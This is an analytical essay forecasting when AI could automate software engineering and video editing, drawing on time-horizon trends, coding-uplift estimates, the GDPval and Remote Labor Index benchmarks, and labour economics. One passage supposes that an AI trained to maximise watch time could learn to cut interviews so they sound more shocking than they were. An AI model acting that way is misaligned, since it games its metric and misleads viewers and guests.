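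In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to argue that this difference is enormous. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the horizon for real assignments at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for assignments that were unclear or impossible. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than the skilled programmers whose times METR uses, so the same assignment would count as much shorter inside a company. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

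Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A possible reason, based on OpenAI's published success rates, is that agents became much more likely to finish long assignments but not much more reliable on short ones. Fitting METR's type of S-shaped curve to the four percentages above gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Four percentages are thin evidence, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of assignment lengths those percentages cover, but the October result matches Naam's.

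On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If they grow at different rates on real work, the date for a job depends heavily on how often its employer can accept failure. A company that tests every program before using it can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time. But it can't dismiss its engineers, because they find and fix the agent's failures.

The time horizon can also give dates for work at which AI is weaker. In 2025, METR estimated that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If that ratio still holds, the horizon for visual computer use is now 16 to 40 minutes. If it also doubles every 3.6 months, it needs 5.3 to 6.6 doublings to reach software's current 27 hours, which puts it 19 to 24 months behind. It would then reach a working month between about April and September 2029.

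It is unclear whether the ratio still holds. METR calculated it mainly from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate ordinary computer programs. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by August, Claude Fable 5 completed 86% of the tasks in a revised version of the test, and the best system completed 90%. But Epoch AI describes the tasks as simple, such as adding page numbers to a document, and found that agents can do many of them with little or no use of the screen.

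*OSWorld2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a harder version of OSWorld, with 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 in the original test. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* reports that the best agents almost never did this on the longest tasks. A horizon of 16 to 40 minutes is consistent with both the high scores on short tasks and the failures on long ones, but so is a somewhat longer horizon.

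The reasons for failure have changed more clearly. When METR made its estimate, it cited a finding that 75% of failures on OSWorld came from inaccurate mouse clicks. In the new test, Yuan and colleagues found that agents no longer struggled with basic screen control but lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. More accurate clicking will not fix these problems, which also affect other kinds of long projects.

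The assumption that all fields improve equally fast is more doubtful than the ratio. METR estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, closing a fortyfold gap would take almost nine years instead of 19 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers, and warned that other work might not have sped up as much. METR had too few examples of fields with short horizons to tell whether they usually catch up.

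For some work, the time horizon means little because longer tasks aren't harder. METR found that a model's success at answering questions about a video barely depended on its length. Forecasting when a job that involves such tasks will be automated requires a different measure.

### From faster engineers to an Automated Coder

Even if the trend were known exactly, someone would have to decide how long a horizon the job requires. For the Automated Coder, Daniel Kokotajlo first required AI to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time. In April 2026, AI Futures reported that he had lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at the doubling time he expected. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had also shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, after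 new models continued the faster recent trend. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

By August, the AI Futures Project had concluded that the method had "huge weaknesses". No one knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the trend will speed up, which can change the date greatly. The group therefore added two other anchors, coding uplift and revenue. It uses each anchor to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be, then models computing power and algorithmic progress to estimate when an AI will reach that level.

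The group gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2x in August, that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x, and that the excess doubled every five months. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how changing one of these estimates affects the result.

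| Current uplift | Uplift needed | Doubling time of the excess | Wait | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The 32x threshold is the median result of the group's full model. Kokotajlo used a lower figure because that model doesn't account for the possibility that AIs do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. The choice shifts the forecast date by less than four months, and the starting value matters much more.

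The evidence for that starting value is poor. METR found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x in a study but thought this was too low, because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey from April, employees' answers averaged 4x. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all work on AI research and development, and the uplift for coding alone should be higher.

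The doubling time is no better established. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview. But the earlier figure was a median for 30 of Claude Code's heaviest users, while the later one was a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth could come from comparing different groups and kinds of average. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because other researchers he respects thought that growth was slower.

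By October, Anthropic employees estimated speedups of up to 12x in informal polls, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taken literally, a 12x speedup would put the Automated Coder less than four months away. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

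Suppose AI does some coding tasks instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. At a 2x uplift, people still do the tasks that used to take half their time. At 20x, they do only the tasks that used to take 5% of it, and at 32x only about 3%. Kokotajlo's estimates therefore imply that in less than two years AI will learn to do nearly all the coding tasks it can't do now.

The full model explicitly assumes that AI will be able to do even the hardest of these tasks once it is capable enough. The AI Futures Project describes the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve that rises with capability. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, AI would approach full automation without ever reaching it, and people would always be better at some important tasks. The group considers this unrealistic, so its curve levels off above 100% and passes 100% at a definite level of capability.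 As with Korinek and Suh's choice between bounded and unbounded work, this assumption guarantees that there is a date for full automation.

The assumption is reasonable for coding, but it doesn't show how long the last tasks will take to automate. In the full model, automation can happen almost all at once or leave a long tail of difficult tasks, depending on a setting the forecasters choose. Uplift so far comes mostly from tasks that were relatively easy to automate, so it is little evidence about the difficult ones. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, suggests that an AI's honesty and judgment could become the limit if they improve more slowly than its technical skill.

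Revenue is easier to measure than uplift but is less closely tied to the job. The leading AI developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The group extends this relationship to the revenue it would expect when an Automated Coder exists, assuming revenue growth slows from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A company could earn a great deal from AI that helps engineers without replacing them, or keep an Automated Coder for its own use before selling it.

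All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each anchor and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three anchors also use the same model of how fast AI capabilities will grow, so an error in that model would shift every date in the same direction.

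Kokotajlo also made a check using *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that he and Lifland helped to write, which describes AI progress in enough detail to compare with events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This check doesn't depend on the anchors, but it assumes that the order of events in the scenario is right.

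The others were more cautious. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%.

### The November revision

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which undermined the August forecasts within three months of their release. Four researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data for the report. Infobae reports that the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast.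 Even Kokotajlo's August version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

The group then tried several new ways to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extrapolating from employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028. Extrapolating from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate of AI's contribution, the median was February 2027. An AI that can replace the best researchers can presumably write their code too, so an Automated Coder should arrive no later than these dates.

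The public can't check most of the evidence behind this revision. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic wrote that METR's assessment "is missing too much", and Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

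METR warned that Anthropic's index consists of easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI has contributed less than Lifland and colleagues assumed, and the forecast dates should be later.

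Zvi Mowshowitz, who is less confident about 2027, thinks forecasters should have moved their dates months earlier, because the companies had already described how quickly they were progressing. Mowshowitz would still be surprised if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development. On that view, forecasts for this job differ by a year or two, much less than the decades that separate forecasts for all jobs.

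A more direct way to track the Automated Coder is to ask people at AI companies what they would give up to keep their coding agents. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question in 2026. To keep the agents for three months, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The milestone requires a company to be willing to lose all its software engineers indefinitely. Answering a hypothetical question about three months is easier than deciding to dismiss colleagues, and the respondents were researchers, not the company's management. But if OpenAI keeps asking, the answers will form a trend that measures the milestone directly, so forecasters won't have to guess what uplift or time horizon corresponds to it.

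## When could AI do a video editor's whole job?

An AI might produce routine clips from a written brief by mid-2027, complete most freelance editing projects by early 2029, and replace a staff editor for a year by 2031. These dates are illustrative, because researchers have measured AI's performance at video editing much less than at software engineering, and there is no long trend to extend. The dates differ mainly because some editors need to know much more than others. Someone who cuts routine clips needs only the footage and the brief, while a staff editor also has to learn what the audience watches, what the boss dislikes, and which problems to raise without being asked.

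### The parts of the job

The United States had 43,500 film and video editors in 2024, with a median salary of $70,980, according to O*NET OnLine's *Film and Video Editors*. Their salaries total roughly $3 billion a year, compared with $226 billion for software engineers. The official job description lists 22 tasks. Most involve working on the footage, such as reviewing it, choosing and trimming shots, and adding sound. Six involve working with other people, such as holding screenings, consulting directors and supervising other staff. The list still includes videotape but leaves out captions and colour correction, which many editors now do. The table below groups the work by the stages of a typical project today.

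| Part of the job | What current systems can do | What makes it hard | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging footage (noting what each shot contains) | Transcribe speech and search it | Hours of video, often with no speech | Compare a sample of notes with the footage |
| Rough cut | Assemble an interview from its transcript | Two takes can have the same words but look very different | Compare with the script and watch for missing material |
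| Pacing and story | Suggest an order and places to cut | No objective score for a good cut | Watch it; audience figures come later |
| Sound | Separate voices, add effects, join speech and music | Fitting the sound to the picture and mood | Measure loudness, then listen |
| Colour | Match one shot to another | The right look is a matter of taste | Measure brightness, then look |
| Graphics and captions | Write captions, titles and simple animations | Names, timing and a consistent style | Compare captions with the speech |
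| Versions | Shorten, resize and export | Keeping the important part of the picture in frame | Mostly automatic checks of length and format |
| Revisions with a client | Match comments to moments in the transcript | Vague comments and changes of mind | The client accepts the result |

The amount of footage is a practical obstacle. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the model accepts text and images, up to a million tokens (the small units into which a model divides its input). A two-hour interview filmed with three cameras produces six hours of footage. If the model processes one still image per second of video, at 1,000 tokens each, that footage would take about 22 million tokens. The transcript would take only about 25,000, so editing from it is far easier. This suits podcasts and lectures but is much less useful for a wedding or a football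 match, where the best moments may have no words.

An agent can work around the limit by searching the transcript, looking only at promising parts and taking notes, but it may then never see the best shot. Timing is also hard to judge from stills. Film usually runs at 24 frames a second, so a model that looks at one still per second misses 23 of every 24 frames. It can detect a black screen that lasts several seconds, but it can't easily tell that a cut comes half a second too early.

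Editors also work in complex programs such as Final Cut Pro, After Effects and Pro Tools, and AI agents have been weak at operating software through its graphical interface. Agents can sometimes get around this by writing code that cuts and joins video files directly, which is enough if the client wants only a finished video. But a team that plans to keep working on the edit needs the project file, with every clip, layer and setting still editable.

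Control of the software will probably improve faster than judgment about the cut. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argued that a task needs to be easy to check and also "grindable", meaning that developers can run thousands of attempts from the same starting point. They can't do this on a live shopping site, which would block the agents, so they have to build copies of popular websites by hand. An editing program is easier because it can run offline in many identical copies. An automatic check can confirm that the agent trimmed the right clip or exported the right format.

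No similar check exists for pacing. A channel can measure how long people watch, but only after publication, and the figure also depends on the guest, the title and the subject. Training an AI to maximise watch time could make its editing worse, because the AI might learn to cut an answer so that it sounds more shocking than it was. That would hold viewers' attention but anger the guest.

### Editing footage and generating new video

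Generating video from a description is a different job from editing existing footage. A wedding film has to show the couple's actual wedding, and a documentary editor can't invent a better answer when an interview is dull. Generated video can fill gaps, such as a shot of a city between two scenes, and it can replace filming altogether in some advertisements and explainers. But progress in generating realistic video is weak evidence that AI can find the best three minutes in six hours of footage.

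Animation is somewhere between the two, since the editor or animator creates most of the pictures. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can make animations and educational videos with sound by writing code. Code gives the model exact control over timing and text, so it can correct one label without changing the rest of the picture. This works well for a diagram of how a pump works but doesn't help an editor choose between two takes of an actor's line.

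Benchmarks tend to mix these kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects, has a single category for video and animation. Two of its published examples are a one-minute animated guide to tree care and five short product animations of a pair of earbuds. In 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the first and GPT-5 failed the second. Neither project resembles cutting a long interview, so an AI could succeed at both and still edit footage poorly.

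### What the benchmarks measure

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of realistic professional tasks. It covers film and video editors among 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task came with reference files and took an expert several hours. Other experts in the same occupation then compared an AI's result with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

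In the first results, experts rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's. Results varied widely between occupations, so this average is a poor predictor of performance in video editing. The graded set also had only five tasks per occupation, so doing well on all of them wouldn't show that AI could do an editor's whole job. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* lists "editors" among the professions whose tasks Claude matched, but this appears to mean editors of text, a separate occupation in the benchmark.

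GPT-5.2 later matched the experts, but that did not mean it could do their whole jobs, partly because Patwardhan and colleagues left out much of what makes the jobs difficult, including work that depended on communication, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. The tasks also came with ready-made briefs, which helped the AI. When the researchers cut the briefs to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. A video editor often starts with a request like "make it feel warmer" and has to find out whether the client means the colours, the music or the choice of answers.

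An average also hides bad failures. When GPT-5 lost to a professional, experts judged its work unusable or worse about 29% of the time and catastrophic, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud, about 3% of the time. GPT-5's work beat the professional's on 39% of tasks, so at most about 2 in 100 results were catastrophic. A freelancer's client might catch such a mistake before publishing. A staff editor who delivers 100 videos a year could lose an important guest or sponsor over just one.

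An AI that often fails can still be worth using if its work is quick to review. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a worker who tries the AI once and does the task again if the result is poor. The expected time is:

AI time + review time + (1 − success rate) × human time

Having AI try a task first, with a person doing it if the AI fails, saves time only if the AI's success rate is higher than the time spent running the AI and reviewing its work divided by the time the person would need. On average, GDPval tasks took people 404 minutes and reviewing the AI's work took 109, so the AI had to succeed at least 27% of the time. Suppose an editor needs six hours to make a three-minute video from two hours of footage. Watching the finished video twice takes six minutes, so an AI that succeeds 2% of the time would be worth trying. If the editor also has to watch all the footage to check that the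 AI hasn't missed anything, the required success rate rises to about 35%. Editors could therefore use AI for years before it can do the job without them.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a freelance editor's work because it tests complete projects. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. Each includes a client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides.

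In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about 6 of the 240. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and others added robotic voice-overs. Agents did better with sound, and in several projects they matched or beat professionals at separating a singer from the accompaniment, creating sound effects, or joining a voice-over to opening and closing music. Video and animation was one of the largest categories, but Mazeika and colleagues gave no separate success rate for it.

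AI did much better on GDPval, whose results appeared in the same month, partly because the tasks were different. The Remote Labor Index left out most writing because AI could already do many such projects, while GDPval includes a lot of writing and office work. The Remote Labor Index projects were also longer, and in GDPval the AI's results got worse as tasks got longer. Agents also failed to check their own work, especially when that meant watching or listening. In GDPval, new instructions raised the share of GPT-5 agents that inspected their work visually from 15% to 97%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

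A year later, the best AI system completed about two in five projects on the Remote Labor Index, up from almost none. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, equivalent to about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. This improvement is the strongest evidence that AI may soon do much freelance creative work, though the success rate for video alone could be well above or below the average.

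Even a perfect score would leave part of a freelance editor's job untested. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that required talking to the client and told agents not to ask questions. Clients often don't know what they want until they see the first version. Evaluators also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each judgment, which was enough in 2025 because most failures were obvious. A client whose name is on a film may watch it several times and notice much smaller faults.

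### Learning what one channel needs

Neither benchmark tests whether an AI gets better at working for the same person. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast and employs human editors, proposed such a test in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). To pass, an AI video editor would have to understand his preferences, the channel and the audience after six months as deeply as a human editor would in that time. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn this well on the job in any white-collar work. That forecast covers more than video editing, so an AI could pass his test earlier and still fall short in other jobs.

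Patel gave even odds that an AI could do a small company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, which is earlier than his date for the video editor's job. The AI would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and submit the form, as well as a competent manager could in a week. This project is long and awkward, but the AI needs to do it only once and most of what it needs to know is written down, whereas a video editor has to keep learning from comments that may be vague or contradictory.

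Patel based his view partly on more than 100 hours spent building AI tools for the podcast. He asked models to tidy transcripts, find good clips for social media and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. They improved during a session when he showed them how he had rewritten a paragraph, but the improvement didn't last into the next session. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience enjoyed, without anyone having to design a training exercise for each part of their work.

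The replies to the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) version of the essay included two good objections. Ryan Greenblatt thought that some extra training on examples, with a little reinforcement learning, would probably solve the particular podcast tasks Patel had described, though nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He agreed that people learn from far fewer examples than AI and are better at judging their own work, but he thought these were differences of degree and were shrinking. Another commenter gave even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI that automated AI research would find the missing methods much sooner.

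The technical difficulty is that a language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that new training can overwrite what a model already knows, a problem called "catastrophic forgetting". A developer can instead leave the weights alone and give the model notes from earlier work. According to Anthropic, saved notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance at a card game three times as much as they improved an earlier model's. This is a form of learning from experience, but a card game has fixed rules and a clear score.

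Notes may work less well for editing. A client's hatred of fast cuts is easy to write down, but it is much harder to describe which pauses they find moving and which they find boring. Patel reported a similar problem in programming, where Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement because its summary of the earlier work left out the reason for it. Notes do have one advantage over changes to the weights, because a new model can read them. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks what would happen to a model's learning if a new version replaced it every two months, and an employer would not want to train a new editor that often.

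Patel has since become much more optimistic about AI in general. In December 2025 he still described himself as moderately pessimistic about the short term. He argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that training AI on millions of checkable tasks made little sense if a system that learned like a human was close. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 and considered 2027 plausible.

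The new forecast covers expertise in general and gives no separate date for video editing or taxes. It implies that AI should pass the editor test by about 2030 instead of 2032, since an AI that couldn't learn a client's preferences would not match the best editors. It affects the 2028 date for taxes less, because that date was already earlier than 2030. Patel has not concluded that current models can do these jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recorded later that month, he said their weak learning still limits their productivity and rejected the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

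Patel's own podcast is a small example of what has changed. In September 2026, a sponsor's message in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* described how his team used an AI agent called Grok Bot. When his editor posted a rough cut, the agent opened the transcript and matched Patel's comments to the moments they referred to. The advertisement shows that he still had an editor and that AI was helping with revisions more than a year after his first trials, though it is poor evidence of how well the agent worked.

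### Three forecasts for one job

Each forecast below gives the date when an AI would have an even chance of being able to meet the standard at a lower cost than a human editor. The dates and ranges are illustrative judgments, although the second forecast starts from a measured trend.

| Version of the milestone | Standard | Most relevant evidence | Even chance | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine clips from a brief | The buyer would publish 9 of 10 clips unchanged | Work with transcripts and sound | Mid-2027 | Already possible to 2030 |
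| Freelance project | The client accepts 9 of 10 ordinary editing projects | Remote Labor Index | Early 2029 | 2027 to 2034 |
| Staff editor | The employer needs no human editor for a year | Patel's test and progress in on-the-job learning | 2031 | 2028 to after 2040 |

In the first version, a company uploads a one-hour interview and asks for ten captioned clips, each under a minute. The transcript contains most of what the AI needs, and software can check the length, the format and most of the captions. The AI still has to choose interesting moments and avoid cuts that change a sentence's meaning. Patel's rating of five out of ten in 2025 suggests that models were then far from getting nine out of ten right. They have improved a great deal since, so mid-2027 seems reasonable. Some companies with simple interviews and modest standards may already be satisfied.

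The Remote Labor Index gives a starting point for the second version. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so it is better to extrapolate the odds, or successes per failure. The success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which raised the odds from 0.026 to 0.70. That is 4.8 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. If this pace continues, the wait for a higher success rate depends on how many more doublings it requires, as with time horizons.

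A 90% success rate means nine successes for each failure. Going from 0.70 successes per failure to nine takes 3.7 doublings, or about ten months. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as its closest competitors, so its result may exaggerate the trend. The table also shows the dates if Claude Opus 5.5's score of 21.3% better reflects where AI stood in November 2026.

| Target | Starting from 41.3% | Starting from 21.3% |
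|---|---|---|
| 80% of all projects | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 90% of all projects | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 90% of video projects, if their odds are a quarter of the average | February 2028 | February 2029 |

The last row assumes that video is harder than the average project, with the odds of success a quarter as high. Claude Fable 5.2 would then succeed on about 15% of video projects, though no published figure confirms this. The forecast adds six months for work that the benchmark leaves out, mainly revisions with the client and projects with many hours of footage. That gives a range from August 2028 to August 2029, with early 2029 in the middle.

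This trend is based on only two dates. As Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains, experts have to evaluate every project by hand, which makes frequent testing difficult and expensive. The remaining projects may also be harder than those AI has already completed, in which case the odds will grow more slowly. But an agent that learned to watch its own videos properly could fix many kinds of failure at once, and the date could then come earlier than the trend suggests.

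To meet the third version, an AI must complete a long series of projects successfully and also do the rest of a staff editor's work, such as remembering last month's mistakes, noticing when the audience is losing interest and telling the producer that an interview needs another question. Other people also depend on the editor. O*NET OnLine reports that 92% of film and video editors have face-to-face discussions every day and 68% consider working in a team extremely important. If the AI needs much longer briefs and the producer has to check all the footage, the producer is doing part of the editor's job.

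For a rough forecast, we can say that AI could do a video editor's whole job once it can complete ordinary projects, learn as a human editor would, and work for a year without a mistake serious enough to make the employer bring a human back.

| Requirement | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Completes ordinary projects | 75% | 85% |
| Learns the channel and its audience | 55% | 75% |
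| Reliable enough for a year | 70% | 85% |
| All three, if they are independent | 29% | 54% |
| All three, if they depend entirely on general progress | 55% | 75% |

The probabilities for learning take into account Patel's original date of 2032, his more recent optimism and the commenter's date of 2028. If the three requirements are independent, the chance that AI can do the whole job reaches 50% in the second half of 2032. If general progress in AI determines all three together, the chance reaches 50% in 2030. The right date is probably in between, because a more capable model would help with everything but might still be bad at learning one person's taste. The forecast is therefore 2031, two years after the date for freelance projects.

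Patel's test would take six months to run, but a channel with good records could get an early indication in a few days. The channel could give an AI five months of rough cuts and the producer's comments on them, ask it to predict the comments on the sixth month's cuts, and compare its predictions with the human editor's. An AI that did as well as the editor would have passed only part of the test, since it would still have to make good cuts itself. But repeating the comparison with each new model would give forecasters a trend in on-the-job learning, which they now lack.

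## Why do people keep jobs whose tasks machines can do?

People may still work as video editors years after AI can do the whole job. Employers keep people for the tasks that machines do badly, and lower prices can attract so many new customers that employment in a job grows while machines take over most of its tasks. Laws and slow-moving organisations delay the change further. Employment can also fall in a job that machines can't do, so the number of people in an occupation is a poor guide to whether AI could replace them.

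### Jobs shrink and grow for other reasons

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the United States to have 21.4% fewer telemarketers in 2035 than in 2025, according to Finance.ua's *Эти профессии могут потерять больше всего рабочих мест к 2035 году*, a Russian-language news report. This is probably partly because more people have joined the national Do Not Call list and companies have moved to other kinds of digital marketing. Neither change requires a machine that can hold a sales conversation. The steepest projected fall, 34.4%, is for typists and word processors, partly because other workers now do their own typing.

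Employers' explanations for layoffs can also mislead. The research firm Forrester concluded in January 2026 that most recent US layoffs had financial causes and that companies were using AI as a scapegoat, according to the Japanese news report *「今のレイオフはAIがスケープゴートに」* (@IT, 2026). Many companies said they would replace a fifth of their staff with AI, but very few had a mature system ready to do the work.

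People can keep a job long after machines are able to do it, so the fact that people still hold a job doesn't show that machines can't do it. AT&T took nearly a century to replace its telephone operators with automatic switching. Some switchboard operators still remain, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to fall by another 26% by 2035.

### When machines do 90% of a job

Suppose machines take over 90% of the hours in a job. The remaining 10% still needs a person, so it is a bottleneck. Each worker can now spend the whole week on that part and complete up to ten times as much work. If checking the machines' output takes another 10% of the original hours, the limit falls to five times as much.

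Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in May 2026 that if machines did 90% of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10%. The economist Joshua Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) that the job might equally employ fewer people. The result depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price.

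In the simplest case, wages are the only cost, the machines are free and competition makes firms pass all the savings on to customers, so the price falls by 90%. The table shows how many of the original 100 workers the industry needs if the elasticity stays constant as the price falls.

| Elasticity of demand | Sales compared with before | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 |
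| 1 | 10 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 316 |

The same technology could eliminate nine jobs in ten or triple the number of workers, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls. A small restaurant that would never pay $500 for a promotional video might order one every month at $50, but a company that has to file one set of accounts a year won't file ten just because accountants are cheaper.

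The simple case overstates how many workers would keep their jobs, because most prices cover more than wages. If the costs of rent, equipment and the AI itself kept the price at half its old level, an elasticity of 1 would only double sales, and the industry would need 20 workers. Keeping all 100 would require an elasticity of about 3.3. Customers also need time to find new uses for a cheaper service, so employment could fall for some years before it recovered.

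### O-rings and weak links

This arithmetic treats the automated and human parts of a job as separate, but in many jobs a failure in one part spoils the rest. The economist Michael Kremer built this into a model in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the qualities of all the tasks, so a product with ten steps that each go right 95% of the time works about 60% of the time.

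In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb applied the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. Suppose an editor spends four hours a day cutting footage and four hours working out what clients want. If a machine takes over the cutting, the editor can spend all eight hours on the clients. In the model, doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality, so the finished work becomes twice as good if the machine cuts as well as the editor did. If the machine cuts only half as well, the finished work is as good as it was before.

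*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an article in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, sets out the general version. For a job with n equally important tasks, of which machines take over k, output stays the same if the machine's quality, as a fraction of the worker's, is:

((n − k) ÷ n)^((n − k) ÷ k)

In a job with ten tasks, a machine that takes over one task needs to be only 39% as good as the worker to be worth using. A machine that takes over nine needs to be 77% as good, because there is less human work left to improve. Above these levels, the worker usually becomes more valuable and may earn more. These figures are correct only if the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks, and if doubling the time spent on a task doubles the quality of the result. That second condition is doubtful. A doctor who looks at a scan for twice as long won't find twice as many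 tumours, so the real benefit of extra attention is probably much smaller.

The model also implies that employers have more reason to automate the last remaining task in a job than one of many. The article imagines a company that must spend $10 million to automate one task. The company saves only some of a worker's time if 19 other tasks still need a person, but it saves the whole salary if that task is the only one left. Jobs that consist of a few core tasks, such as long-distance truck driving and warehouse picking, are therefore at more risk than their present use of AI suggests. A management consultant, by contrast, does at least seven or eight things that depend on each other.

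One reader of the article was less optimistic about the consultant's future, arguing that companies may have little reason to automate the remaining tasks of a complicated job until very few are left, and then a strong reason to automate those too. The consultant's pay and prospects would improve for years and then collapse, without a gradual decline as a warning.

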